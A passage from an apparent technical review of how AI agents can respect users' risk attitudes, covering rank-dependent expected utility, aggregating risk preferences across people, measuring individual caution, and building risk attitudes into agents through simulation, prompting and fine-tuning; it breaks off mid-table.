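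One way to resolve the conflict is to give up dominance and evaluate options by each person's certainty equivalents. For Ann and Bob these are the REUs in the first table, so their sum again favors X. Fleurbaey and Zuber warn that evaluations based on certainty equivalents may be inconsistent over time. In this example, the AI prefers X before the coin lands and Y afterward, whichever side comes up. According to Cibinel, Ittay Nissan-Rozen also found in 2020 that people who evaluate outcomes by total well-being face the conflict between Pareto and dominance.

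### The veil of ignorance

Another approach is to ask what someone would choose if she didn't know which of the affected people she was. Harsanyi used this idea, later called the veil of ignorance, in a separate 1953 argument. His impartial observer has an equal chance of being each person and maximizes expected utility, so she prefers whichever distribution has the higher average utility. Buchak keeps the veil but gives the observer the most cautious reasonable risk attitude. The observer then gives more weight to people who are worse off, and the resulting view is called rank-weighted utilitarianism. With r(p) = p², for example, a distribution that gives two people utilities of 2 each is worth 2 to her, while one that gives them 4 and 0 is worth only 1.

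For Ann and Bob, the observer has four equally likely positions, because she doesn't know who she is or how the coin will land. Under X the positions are worth 0, 4, 4 and 10, and under Y they are worth 0, 6, 6 and 10. Y is better with any ordinary risk function, and with r(p) = p² it is worth 3.625 compared with 2.625 for X. Buchak would justify Y to each of them by saying that they would have chosen it if they hadn't known who they were or how cautious they were. Ann and Bob could reply that they do know, and that they both prefer X.

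Buchak didn't discuss how rank-weighted utilitarianism should evaluate policies with uncertain outcomes. Nebel describes three ways to extend it and finds a problem with each. His examples have two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states. Both people have the risk attitude r(p) = p², and within each state the worse-off person gets a weight of 3/4 and the better-off person 1/4.

| Option | State 1: Cat, Dan (weighted average) | State 2: Cat, Dan (weighted average) | REU for Cat, Dan | Value behind the veil |
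|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 (32) | 56, 24 (32) | 38, 26 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 (29) | 60, 32 (39) | 39, 29 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 (26) | 56, 32 (38) | 32, 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 (31) | 24, 52 (31) | 31, 31 | 31 |

The first method evaluates the distribution in each state and then applies the risk function to the results. It ranks C, at 32, above D, at 31.5, although both Cat and Dan prefer D. This is because it penalizes a risk to the social average that neither person faces. The second method calculates each person's REU and then gives more weight to the lower one. It ranks E, at 32, above D, at 31.5, even though D has a better distribution in both states.

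The third method takes the veil literally and treats all four positions as possible positions of one person. It avoids both of those mistakes, but it violates dominance by ranking F above C, which has a better distribution in every state. It also violates Pareto by ranking F above E, which Cat and Dan both prefer to F. Both violations arise because the method discards the information about who gets which amount in which state.

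Nebel thinks this undermines Buchak's use of the veil to support a theory of distribution, since she wants choices to be justifiable to each person, but he doesn't think it refutes REU or rank-weighted utilitarianism. An AI developer can use the veil as a rough test of whether a rule favors particular people, but should not use it to make the final choice when the outcomes are uncertain.

### Letting risk attitudes affect priority

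The remaining option is to give up the assumption that names don't matter. Cibinel considers a case with two sick people. One medicine will fully cure one of them, with equal chances for each, and leave the other ill, so their well-being will be 10 and 0. Another will partly cure both, leaving each at 5. Ex ante Pareto favors the first medicine if both people are risk-seeking and the second if both are cautious.

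The first medicine's two possible outcomes are equally good, since they differ only in who recovers. So it can be the better choice only if an outcome of 10 and 0 is better than one of 5 and 5, and the worse choice only if 5 and 5 is better. The ranking of these outcomes must therefore depend on the patients' risk attitudes, even though their levels of well-being are the same in both versions of the case. Cibinel concludes that welfarism, the view that only well-being matters in evaluating outcomes, is false. He restricts the argument to people who share the chooser's evidence and probabilities and whose preferences are rational and reasonable, which makes overriding a unanimous preference hard to defend.

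The risk-prioritarian reading of Harsanyi's theorem turns this conclusion into a rule. It keeps the weighted sum of utilities but doesn't treat utility as a measure of well-being. Each person's utility function converts well-being into social value, and its shape depends on her risk attitude. The rule requires people who satisfy expected utility theory, so Ann and Bob need curved utility functions in place of their risk functions. For a level of well-being w between 0 and 10, these functions fit their valuations of the coin flip:

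u(w) = √(w/10) for Ann, and u(w) = 1 − √(1 − w/10) for Bob

With equal weights, X is worth 0.63 + 0.50 = 1.13 and Y is worth 0.50 + 0.37 = 0.87. X is also better in each state, 1.63 to 1.37 on heads and 0.63 to 0.37 on tails. The rule thus selects X, the option Ann and Bob want, and satisfies ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance.

The drawback is clearest if the coin lands tails. X then gives Ann 4 and Bob nothing, while Y gives Bob 6 and Ann nothing. The rule ranks Ann's smaller benefit above Bob's larger one because she is cautious, even though no risk remains. In Fleurbaey and Zuber's terms, it violates the principle that risk attitudes are irrelevant when there is no risk.

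Defenders reply that the rule doesn't favor Ann as such. Bob gets priority at high levels of well-being, which is why the rule prefers X on heads, and if the two swapped risk attitudes, they would swap priorities too. This answers the charge of favoritism, but many people will still find it strange that a person's attitude to gambling should affect her share when the outcome is certain. Cibinel proves that any theory that respects people's risk attitudes in his sense either fails to respect the value of well-being in at least one way, or gives people different priority in riskless choices because of those attitudes.

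The rule also needs a common scale, because multiplying a person's utilities by any positive number doesn't change her choices. The functions above run from 0 to 1 for both people. *Collective decisions under uncertainty* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) uses the same scaling in a different family of rules. These rules calculate the weighted sum of people's scaled utilities for each set of weights under consideration and judge an option by its lowest sum, so an option can't do well just because one person's weight is high.

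In a 2022 paper, Cibinel instead tries to resolve Blessenohl's dilemma by considering the complaints that people could make. The idea has some appeal here. If the AI chooses Y and the coin lands tails, Ann gets nothing and can complain that she wanted the certain 4. If it lands heads, Bob can complain that he wanted the gamble and would have won. If the AI chooses X, Ann may regret missing the 10 and Bob may regret losing, but each of them preferred X before the toss. If complaints are counted this way, X is easier to justify to both.

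### Separate agents and joint choices

A developer can often avoid choosing a rule by giving each person a separate agent. Suppose Ann can have either the certain 4 or the coin flip, and Bob can independently have either the certain 6 or the flip. Ann's agent takes the 4 and Bob's takes the flip. The combined result is X, and Y would have had a better distribution, so the theorems still apply to anyone who ranks the combined results. But neither agent has to rank them, and neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to want the other's agent to choose differently.

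Giving each person her own agent works if her result depends only on that agent's choice, strangers don't bear the risk, and nobody is responsible for the overall result. Personal risk settings are easiest to defend under the same conditions. A health service with a fixed budget fails the last condition because it is responsible for how much good the money does overall, and giving each patient an agent wouldn't remove that responsibility.

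Giving each person a separate agent can't remove the conflict when everyone has to share one option. Two people in the same car take the same route, and a family on a joint holiday depends on the same flight connection. Their agents can recommend different options, but someone still has to combine the recommendations. In a small group, the AI can at least show everyone the possible results before it acts. If Ann and Bob both still want X after seeing that Y has the better distribution either way, a family assistant would need a strong reason to overrule them.

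People can sometimes also trade risks after a joint choice. Suppose the numbers are amounts of money, and Ann and Bob each value money in proportion to its amount. Under Y, Ann holds a coin flip she doesn't want and Bob holds a certain 6. If Bob pays Ann 5 for her flip, she has 5 for certain, and he has 11 on heads and 1 on tails, which is worth 1 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.5 to him. Both are then better off than under X however the coin lands. The conflict arose because Y gave the risk to Ann rather than Bob, and the trade corrects this. An assistant that handles shared finances should look for such trades before it applies any rule for combining risk attitudes. Health and physical safety usually can't be traded this way.

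Thousands of pension members will rarely all prefer one fund to another, so ex ante Pareto will seldom decide between funds. The choice of rule still matters because adding individual REUs, unlike using an average risk attitude, gives weight to how strongly each member likes or dislikes a fund.

### Paired agents that had to settle on one location

If each person has an agent but the choice is joint, the agents may negotiate. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports how language-model agents behave in a simple version of this situation. The researchers adapted a foraging game that 764 people had already played in pairs.

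Players chose among nine numbered locations. The reward grew with the square of the location's number, but a predator was also more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations. Players knew the rewards but had to learn the risk of an attack, and each attack caused a fixed loss. Each player first played 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, each player predicted the other's choice, and both chose at the same time. The midpoint of their choices became the joint location, and they shared the gains and losses equally.

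All 800 agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024. Okada and colleagues gave them written personas that made them risk averse, risk neutral or risk seeking. When playing alone, the risk-averse agents chose an average location of 3.1, the risk-neutral agents 4.5 and the risk-seeking agents 7.2. In pairs, agents moved toward each other, as people do, but in a different way.

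| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average move toward the partner by the more cautious player | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Average move toward the partner by the bolder player | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Change in the next choice per step of distance from the partner | −0.37 | −0.08 |
| Change in the next choice per step of the partner's last move | −0.15 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Estimated weight on the partner's preference | 0.34 | 0.21 |

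Among people, the bolder partner conceded more, while among agents the more cautious one did. When one person moved closer to their partner, the partner tended to do the same, but the agents showed no detectable sign of this. Their convergence seems to have come more from the rewards, since they were more likely to compromise when it increased their own earnings. For 42% of the agents, the estimated weight on the partner's preference was zero or negative.

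The effect on a cautious agent could be large. When Okada and colleagues paired averse agents with risk-seeking ones, the average choice was 5.7, compared with about 5.1 if neither agent had changed its choices. Predators caught these pairs in 42% of rounds, whereas they caught averse agents playing alone in about 15%. The average payoff per round also rose, from 7.7 for averse agents alone to 15.9 for the mixed pairs. A risk-neutral person would welcome the higher payoff despite the added risk, but someone who had asked for a cautious agent might not.

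After each round, the players also divided the credit or blame for the result. People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, and those who gave more weight to their partner's preferences showed less of this bias. The agents showed a smaller bias, which was not significantly related to the weight they gave their partners once Okada and colleagues accounted for the distance between partners. Asking an agent how responsible it was would therefore reveal little about how it had compromised.

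The experiment used one model, and newer ones may behave differently. Written personas may also make agents more rigid than people are, which could partly explain the lack of mutual concessions. Okada and colleagues did not test a person paired with an agent. Still, a developer whose agents bargain for users should check which side gives way. If the cautious agents usually do, the joint choice will favor bold users, even though nobody intended this.

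## Measuring a person's risk attitude

An assistant that defers to people's risk attitudes, or bargains on their behalf, needs some estimate of how cautious they are. A good measure has to be valid, capturing risk attitude and not something else, such as tastes or beliefs about the odds. It also has to be reliable, giving similar results when repeated. Clatterbuck and colleagues devote their third paper largely to how well the available measures meet these standards. They also note that what people say about risk can differ from what they do, and that it isn't obvious which an assistant should follow. For example, someone who keeps missing flights may not want her assistant to take the same risks when it plans her trips.

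### Self-report, observation and population data

The simplest method is to ask people about their past choices. A travel assistant could ask a user how early she reached the airport on each of her last ten trips and how often she missed a flight, then choose the risk function that best fits her answers. But people forget details, especially the options they turned down. They remember bad and unusual experiences best, and they tend to describe themselves flatteringly.

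General questions seem to work better. The economist Thomas Dohmen and his coauthors surveyed about 22,000 Germans on how willing they were to take risks. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's overall attitudes. Reports about smoking, traffic offenses, sports and choice of occupation were also informative and predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money.

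These answers don't isolate risk attitude, though. A smoker may be bold, enjoy smoking more than other people do, or underestimate the danger. Researchers also have no agreed way to turn a score of 7 out of 10 into a value for r(0.5).

Observing a person's choices avoids the problems of memory. An investment assistant with access to a user's trading history can fit a risk function to what she bought and what else was on sale that day. These data are highly relevant because the assistant will make the same kind of choice for her. But it may assume that she considered and rejected shares she never looked at, or mistake her optimism about a company for boldness. The estimate also depends on whether she was buying or selling, because people usually demand more to sell a gamble than they would pay to buy it. An assistant that used only her selling prices would judge her to be bolder than one that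 used only her buying prices.

If the assistant knows nothing about a user's risk attitude, it can start from the population average and adjust it for groups the user belongs to. In many studies, for example, women are more cautious than men on average. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, found this difference when the stakes were a few dollars but not when they were much higher. An adjustment based on the small stakes would therefore have been wrong for the decisions that mattered most. Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry that such adjustments stereotype people.

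### Choices between gambles

Economists often measure risk attitudes by offering gambles with stated probabilities, so that differences in belief matter less. They use three main formats.

In an ordered lottery task, a person picks her favorite from a menu of options that runs from safe to risky. Dohmen and his coauthors asked people to imagine winning €100,000 and to say how much they would put into an investment that was equally likely to double or halve. The answer is usually read as a measure of caution. Under REU, though, a person who values every euro equally values each euro invested at 0.5 + 1.5r(0.5), so she should invest everything if r(0.5) is above 1/3 and nothing if it is below. Someone who invests €40,000 must have another reason for stopping there, such as the diminishing value of money.

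In a second format, the person chooses between two gambles at a time, with the pairs drawn at random. The researcher then finds the utility and risk functions that make the person's choices most likely. Each question is easy to understand, and an algorithm can instead pick the most informative next pair. But each answer provides little information, and people are least consistent when two options are close in value, which is when their choices would be most informative.

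The third format, the multiple price list, is the most widely used. Holt and Laury's version has ten rows, each with a choice between two options:

- Option A pays $2.00 with probability q and $1.60 otherwise.
- Option B pays $3.85 with probability q and $0.10 otherwise.

The probability q of the higher prize is 10% in the first row and rises by 10 percentage points per row to 100% in the last. Most people start with A and switch to B at some point, and the number of A choices measures their caution. B has the higher expected payoff when 3.35q exceeds 1.50, which means q is above about 0.448. A risk-neutral person therefore chooses A four times and then switches.

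Some people switch back and forth between the two options, which makes their answers hard to interpret. In Holt and Laury's first low-stakes list, 28 of 212 people went back to A after choosing B. Better instructions can reduce this switching. In *Multiple Switching Behavior in Multiple Price Lists*, Bruner (2007) read participants a script stressing that only one of their decisions would determine their earnings. Repeated switching fell from 13.3% to 2.3% in one version of the list and from 25.8% to 6.7% in another.

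Presenting choices in a list can also affect what people choose. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment more often when the choice was part of a list. An assistant that used a list to measure its user's caution might therefore take more risks than the user would take if the user were offered the same choices one at a time.

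### Separating utility from the risk function

Suppose Rosa values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². She prefers B when r(q) is above 0.448, which means q is above about 0.67, so she chooses A six times. Sam has no pure risk aversion, but each extra dollar matters less to him as he gets more, and his utility from x dollars is √x. He prefers B when q is above about 0.63, so he also chooses A six times, and you can't tell from the list which of them is averse to risk itself.

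Asking more questions about gambles that pay x dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise wouldn't distinguish Rosa from Sam. Rosa values such a gamble at p²x dollars. Sam gives it a utility of p√x, which is the utility of p²x dollars for certain, so the two agree about every gamble of this form. This fits the result from Diecidue and colleagues about mixing gambles with the worst outcome.

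Rosa and Sam disagree about other gambles:

| Question | Rosa: u(x) = x, r(p) = p² | Sam: u(x) = √x, r(p) = p |
|---|---|---|
| Safe choices in Holt and Laury's list | 6 | 6 |
| Value of a coin flip between $100 and nothing | $25 | $25 |
| Value of a coin flip between $200 and $100 | $125 | $146 |
| Sure $100, or 10% chance of $200, 89% of $100 and 1% of nothing | Sure $100 | Gamble |
| 11% chance of $100, or 10% chance of $200 | 10% chance of $200 | 10% chance of $200 |

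The last two rows are an Allais pair with smaller prizes. Rosa makes the Allais choices, while Sam, who maximizes expected utility, doesn't.

Because of this distinction, an assistant should accept a sure $135 in place of the $200-or-$100 coin flip for Rosa but not for Sam. It could also count Sam's caution twice. If it correctly learned his utility function and then added r(p) = p² because of his six safe choices, it would value the $100 coin flip at $6.25, although he values it at $25.

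*What Can Multiple Price Lists Really Tell Us about Risk Preferences?* (Drichoutis and Lusk, 2012) proposes adding a second list. Holt and Laury's list has eleven different probabilities but only four prizes, so it contains much more information about the risk function than about utility. In the second list, every gamble is a coin flip and only the prizes change. Rosa makes eight safe choices in it, and Sam makes six.

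Two lists still don't determine Rosa's utility and risk functions. Someone with u(x) = x^0.75 and r(p) = p^1.5 would also make six safe choices in the first list and eight in the second. Keeping every probability at 50% doesn't remove the effect of risk attitude under REU either, because r(0.5) may differ from 0.5. That works only under Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 theory, which gives both prizes the same weight.

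A more thorough approach, the trade-off method, measures utility first. Bleichrodt and Pinto used it with 51 economics students in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis* (2000). The students imagined having either disease A or disease B, with equal probability. One treatment would give them 55 more years of life if they had A and none if they had B. The other would give them 45 years if they had A and x years if they had B. Each student said what value of x would make the treatments equally good. Bleichrodt and Pinto then replaced the zero with that answer and asked the question again, repeating this with each new answer.

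Because the probabilities never change, each answer adds the same amount of utility as the one before, whatever the student's risk function. If Rosa and Sam valued years as they value dollars, Rosa's first three answers would be 3.3, 6.7 and 10 years, and Sam's would be 0.5, 2.0 and 4.5 years. Rosa's evenly spaced answers would indicate a linear utility function, and the growing gaps between Sam's would indicate a concave one.

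The second stage measures the risk function. In the version in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (Abdellaoui, 2000), the researcher finds what chance of a large outcome the person values as much as a smaller outcome for certain. For example, the third step in the sequence has half the utility of the sixth. Rosa would need a 71% chance of the sixth step to give up a certain third step, because 0.71² is about 0.5, whereas Sam would need a 50% chance.

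Bleichrodt and Pinto found that the most common risk function for years of life had the same general shape as in experiments with money, overweighting small probabilities and underweighting larger ones. The method gives an assistant what it needs for REU, but it is laborious. Each student attended two personal interviews, two weeks apart, and few people would do that to set up an assistant for everyday tasks such as booking restaurants.

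### What people choose when the money is real

Holt and Laury gave their list to students and business school faculty at three American universities, paying each person for one randomly selected row. They then multiplied the prizes by 20, first hypothetically and then with real money, though not everyone did both versions. In the table, people who made four safe choices count as risk neutral.

| Prizes | Risk seeking | Risk neutral | Risk averse | Average safe choices |
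|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $3.85, real | 8% | 26% | 66% | 5.2 |
| Up to $77, hypothetical | 15% | 29% | 56% | 4.9 |
| Up to $77, real | 6% | 13% | 81% | 6.0 |

Across these conditions, 56–81% of people were risk averse, 13–29% were risk neutral and 6–15% were risk seeking. Risk aversion was the most common attitude in every condition, but a risk-averse default would have been wrong for 19–44% of participants.

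Smaller groups faced even larger prizes. With real prizes 90 times the original amounts, people made 7.2 safe choices on average, and 6 of 18 refused any chance of the lowest prize, $9. Multiplying every prize by 90 wouldn't change the row in which Rosa or Sam switches. To explain the increase, an assistant would need a utility function with a different shape or a risk function that changes with the stakes. Buchak's theory doesn't allow the risk function to change in this way. A user's answers to questions about a few dollars would probably make her seem bolder than she is with her savings.

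Binswanger (1980), in *Attitudes toward Risk*, ran an earlier experiment with 240 farming households in six villages in India. Participants chose one coin toss from a menu, and the stakes rose over several weeks until the top prize exceeded an unskilled laborer's monthly income. These were the main options at the highest real stakes, with the choices of 118 heads of household:

| Heads / tails, in rupees | Chosen by | r(0.5) for someone who values every rupee equally |
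|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 2.5% | Below 0.10 |
| 45 / 95 | 5.1% | 0.10–0.17 |
| 40 / 120 | 34.8% | 0.17–0.25 |
| 30 / 150 | 39.8% | 0.25–0.33 |
| 10 / 190 | 6.8% | 0.33–0.50 |
| 0 / 200 | 1.7% | Above 0.50 |

Another 9.3% chose options that were riskier than an alternative but paid no more on average. About three-quarters picked one of the two middle options. If they valued every rupee equally, their r(0.5) was between 1/6 and 1/3, a range centered on Rosa's value of 0.25. But since every option was a coin toss, diminishing marginal value could explain the choices equally well.

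Wealth had little effect on these choices, but people who had won earlier tosses tended to take more risk in later ones. This tendency was still detectable weeks afterward. An assistant that measured a user's attitude just after a good week in the stock market might therefore record a temporary mood.

### Hypothetical choices and real ones

Holt and Laury's results suggest that people underestimate how cautious they will be when a lot of money is at stake. Of the 93 people who answered the 20-fold list for both hypothetical and real money, 44 chose the safe option more often with real money, 7 chose it less often and 42 chose it equally often.

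Other economists objected that people had always answered a low-stakes list before the one with high real stakes, and that this order might have exaggerated the effect of raising the prizes. Holt and Laury therefore gave each person only one list in a 2005 follow-up, also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Multiplying real prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7. With hypothetical prizes, it rose only from 5.6 to 5.7.

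Binswanger found a larger discrepancy between interviews and games. Before the experiment, his team had interviewed farmers about imaginary farming decisions. About 61% seemed extremely or severely risk averse, compared with under 8% in the game with the highest real stakes. The answers also depended on who asked. In one village, one investigator classified 20 of 33 people as extremely risk averse, while another classified only 10 of the same 33 that way. The interviews may have shown more risk aversion than the games partly because they concerned a whole income rather than a single windfall.

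The evidence on hypothetical questions is mixed. Bleichrodt and Pinto cite several studies in which real and hypothetical choices gave similar results. Once Binswanger's farmers had played the real game with the highest stakes, their hypothetical answers no longer differed significantly from their real choices. An assistant may therefore get better answers about imagined choices from a user who has recently made similar choices for real.

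Different methods also give conflicting results. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 2014 review in which Holt and Laury found little evidence that people's risk attitudes in one task correlate with their attitudes in another. Even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changed with the method. Researchers could easily correct for a fixed bias, but a change in ranking means the tasks may be measuring different things.

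A person's risk attitude also varies between areas of life. In Dohmen's survey, people's reported attitudes to driving, money, health, sport and career correlated at about 0.5, so an attitude in one area accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in another. A single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation overall. A general question about risk is therefore useful, but an assistant can't reliably infer how much risk a user wants in her pension from her behaviour in another area, such as how early she leaves for the airport.

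### Five classes from one question

For these reasons, Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend starting with a single question. A user rates her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and her answer puts her in one of five classes:

| Answer | Class | Example: arrival before an international flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
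| 4–6 | Average aversion (the default) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The developer prepares an agent for each class. The agent can then adjust to the user's choices and feedback, but what it learns about her travel doesn't affect how it handles her health or her money. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect this to work better than learning alone, because a detailed model fitted to a few noisy answers will mostly fit the noise. They haven't tested this prediction.

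The results from Drichoutis and Lusk's two lists give it some support. They estimated utility and risk functions from the choices of 84 Greek students, then predicted the same students' choices in a third list. At low stakes, estimates from Holt and Laury's list alone predicted 83.6% of choices correctly, and adding the second list didn't raise that figure. With prizes five times larger, adding the second list again didn't increase the number of correct predictions, but it did give better estimates of how likely each choice was. The third list used the same prizes as Holt and Laury's, which probably favored the simpler model.

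Using a rough class may also do the user little harm. In Thoma's treatment case, suppose a patient's true risk function is r(p) = p^1.5, but the agent uses r(p) = p², the function for her class. The gamble is as bad for her as a certain loss of 2.63 years, but the agent treats it as equivalent to a certain loss of 3.42. It will choose wrongly only when the safer treatment involves a loss between those amounts, and by her own valuation she will lose at most 0.79 years from the mistake. Errors of that proportion matter a great deal for medical treatment but hardly at all for restaurant bookings.

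A more serious weakness is that the classes mix risk attitude with everything else that affects behavior. Someone may arrive six hours early because she likes airports, or one hour early because she hates waiting. Whoever chooses the example behaviors needs to account for the user's other preferences, or the agent will make the same mistake as an observer who can't distinguish Rosa from Sam.

Newer work offers alternatives but doesn't yet show that they are better. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews ways to make language models choose as particular users would, such as giving the model a persona, a written description of the user. Models don't follow personas consistently, especially when the preferences are uncommon, and they can fall into stereotypes. The five classes have the same problem if the developer implements them as written descriptions,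 and it may be worst for users in the two extreme classes.

Another approach is to show the model a few of the user's past choices. Reusens and colleagues cite several papers that do this but don't compare its accuracy with that of a self-reported class. They also describe LoRe, a method that represents each user's preferences as a weighted mixture of a few shared patterns. The system has to learn only the weights for each user, so it might need fewer choices than a separate model for each user would. LoRe could be a useful compromise between five fixed classes and a fully individual risk function.

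In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) give a reason to prefer observed behavior to artificial questions. They gave language models 24 personas and measured their preferences with 15 standard tasks. These measurements did not consistently predict how the models behaved in three games about cooperation, but estimates from one game helped predict behavior in the others. The study tested models rather than people, and social preferences rather than risk attitudes, so it is only indirect evidence about how to measure a user's caution.

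A few choices could still improve on a self-reported class. Suppose a user is equally likely to be cautious or bold. Cautious people choose the safe option 80% of the time, and bold people choose it 20% of the time. If she makes three safe choices and her errors are independent, the odds that she is cautious are 64 to 1. But if all three questions are hypothetical and people generally misjudge their caution in such questions, her errors aren't independent and the odds are much lower. Three real choices from the area where the assistant will act would be better evidence than a long list of hypothetical lotteries.

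For rare and serious decisions, the assistant can often avoid measuring the user's risk attitude by describing the options and asking her to choose. Her answer is a real choice about the case at hand, and nobody has to work out how much of it comes from her values and how much from her attitude to risk. The assistant needs an estimate mainly for the many smaller choices she will never see.

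## Building a risk attitude into an AI and testing it

A developer who has estimated a user's risk function, r, still has to make the agent act on it. If the agent calculates its choices explicitly, this takes a few lines of code. It is harder with a language model, because the model has no separate setting for r and its training may already have made it cautious or bold.

### An agent that calculates

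The agent predicts what could happen after each action, usually by running a simulation many times. It scores each simulated result by how much the user values it, then applies the REU formula, giving each of the n results a probability of 1/n. It takes the action with the highest REU.

Suppose a travel assistant compares two routes. The first always scores 60. Ten simulations of the second score 0, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90 and 100, an average of 69, so the assistant books the second route for a risk-neutral user. For a cautious user who scores journeys the same way but has r(p) = p², the weights fall from 19% for the worst journey to 1% for the best. The second route's REU is then 55.3, so the assistant books the first.

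The simulation is the weak point because it can miss rare disasters. A disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening in each run has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs. The function r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), which favored staying in the lane in Thoma's car example, gives such a disaster a weight of 3.2%, so missing it could reverse the AI's choice. Developers who serve cautious users would need to simulate rare failures deliberately and then adjust the results to reflect how rarely those failures happen.

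In reinforcement learning, agents usually learn to predict the average total reward of an action. Some methods predict the whole distribution instead, so a designer can apply a distortion risk measure, which reweights the cumulative probabilities before averaging. If the rewards are utilities, this is the same calculation as REU. Conditional value at risk, a common measure, averages only the worst results. If it uses the worst fifth, r(p) is 0 up to p = 0.8 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second route then scores 25, the average of 0 and 50, and would still score 25 if the other eight journeys were much better. Few users are that cautious about travel. The designer also has to apply the measure to complete plans, because an agent that reapplies it at every step may abandon its own plans.

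Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use a related calculation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study AIXI, a theoretical model of a general learning agent that no real computer could run exactly. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions, so its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter value its options with a Choquet integral, which in their setting assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation. For example, if an option gives 10 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, the agent has no prediction for the remaining 0.2. If 0 is the worst possible outcome, the option is worth 5.

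REU is also a Choquet integral, with r(P) in place of the incomplete probabilities, but its caution comes from the user's attitude to known risks rather than from missing probabilities. If AIXI learned that the missing 20% would also pay 10, it would raise its value for the option to the full average of 7. A user with r(p) = p² would still value the option at only 4.9. Wyeth and Hutter add that viewing the predictions as incomplete doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. An agent's pessimism about unknown outcomes is therefore a poor substitute for the user's risk attitude.

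### Prompts, examples and training

A developer can try to give a language model a risk attitude by describing the attitude, showing examples of it, or training the model on it. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared all three methods on six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small by current standards.

Prompts that described a risk attitude moved all six models in the requested direction, but this control was too rough for a user who wants a particular degree of caution. On a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.6 with a neutral prompt, 42.2 when the prompt encouraged risk and 14.7 when it encouraged caution.

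Wang and colleagues chose a target utility function, used it to choose between gambles, and showed the models up to 40 of those choices in the prompt. The models did not get better at predicting the other choices when given more examples. This suggests that an assistant may struggle to learn its user's risk attitude from a list of past decisions, although larger models may learn more from such a list.

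Training worked much better. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the target's choices, while direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to prefer the target's choice to the rejected one. Across six models and six targets, the DPO models matched the target on 85–98% of new choices, and DPO beat supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations. With four options instead of two, the DPO models still matched 71–94%. On a questionnaire about several areas of life, however, the trained models differed mainly in their attitudes to financial risk, so training on money gambles may leave a model's attitude to health risks almost unchanged.

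All six targets put the caution or boldness into the utility function, and none had a separate risk function r. A developer could use the same methods with choices generated by REU, but the results don't show that a model would learn r. It might instead learn a curved utility function that fits the training gambles. Testing it on a few Allais pairs held out of training would help reveal this.

### Caution as a side effect of alignment training

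Training for other purposes can also change a model's risk attitude. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 language models, then fine-tuned five of them on question-and-answer pairs that promote harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. The five models became more cautious. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its willingness to take risks by 2–8%, depending on the task.

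The effect was clearest in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which began with the lowest ethics scores:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks, 0–10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars invested out of $10 in a risky asset | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Dollars invested out of $100 in the same asset | 58.75 | 0 |
| Choice from a menu, 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
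| Share of savings in a stock fund, 0–10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Investing nothing is less extreme than it looks. The risky asset has a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. As with the investment question in Dohmen's survey, someone who values every dollar equally should invest all or nothing. Here they should invest everything if r(0.33) is above about 0.286 and nothing if it is below. If r(p) is a power of p, any exponent above about 1.13 leads them to invest nothing.

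More worryingly, instructions didn't always override the caution. When Ouyang and colleagues told the fully trained model to love risk, it still invested nothing in this asset, while the original model invested $8.16. But a version trained only on harmlessness invested $9.00 under the same instruction, so alignment training doesn't always make a model's risk attitude hard to change. The fully trained Mistral also scored much worse on a test of sentiment (17%, down from 70%), so the training could have made it gloomier as well as more cautious. The other four models became more cautious without a similar drop.

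The change could harm users. When Ouyang and colleagues had models forecast companies' investment from transcripts of earnings calls, light or moderate alignment sometimes improved the forecasts, but heavy alignment made them too low. A cautious model may therefore make biased predictions as well as cautious choices, and the user can't correct the bias by changing r.

### Risk attitudes from limited resources

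An agent can also act as if it were bold or cautious without being trained to. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) analyze agents that maximize their expected total reward but must stop when a budget runs out. Such an agent can't lose more than it has left, so it ignores any loss beyond that amount.

In their example, an assistant's user will end the conversation if her accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. She has 10 units left, and the assistant has one more reply to give.

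| Reply | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
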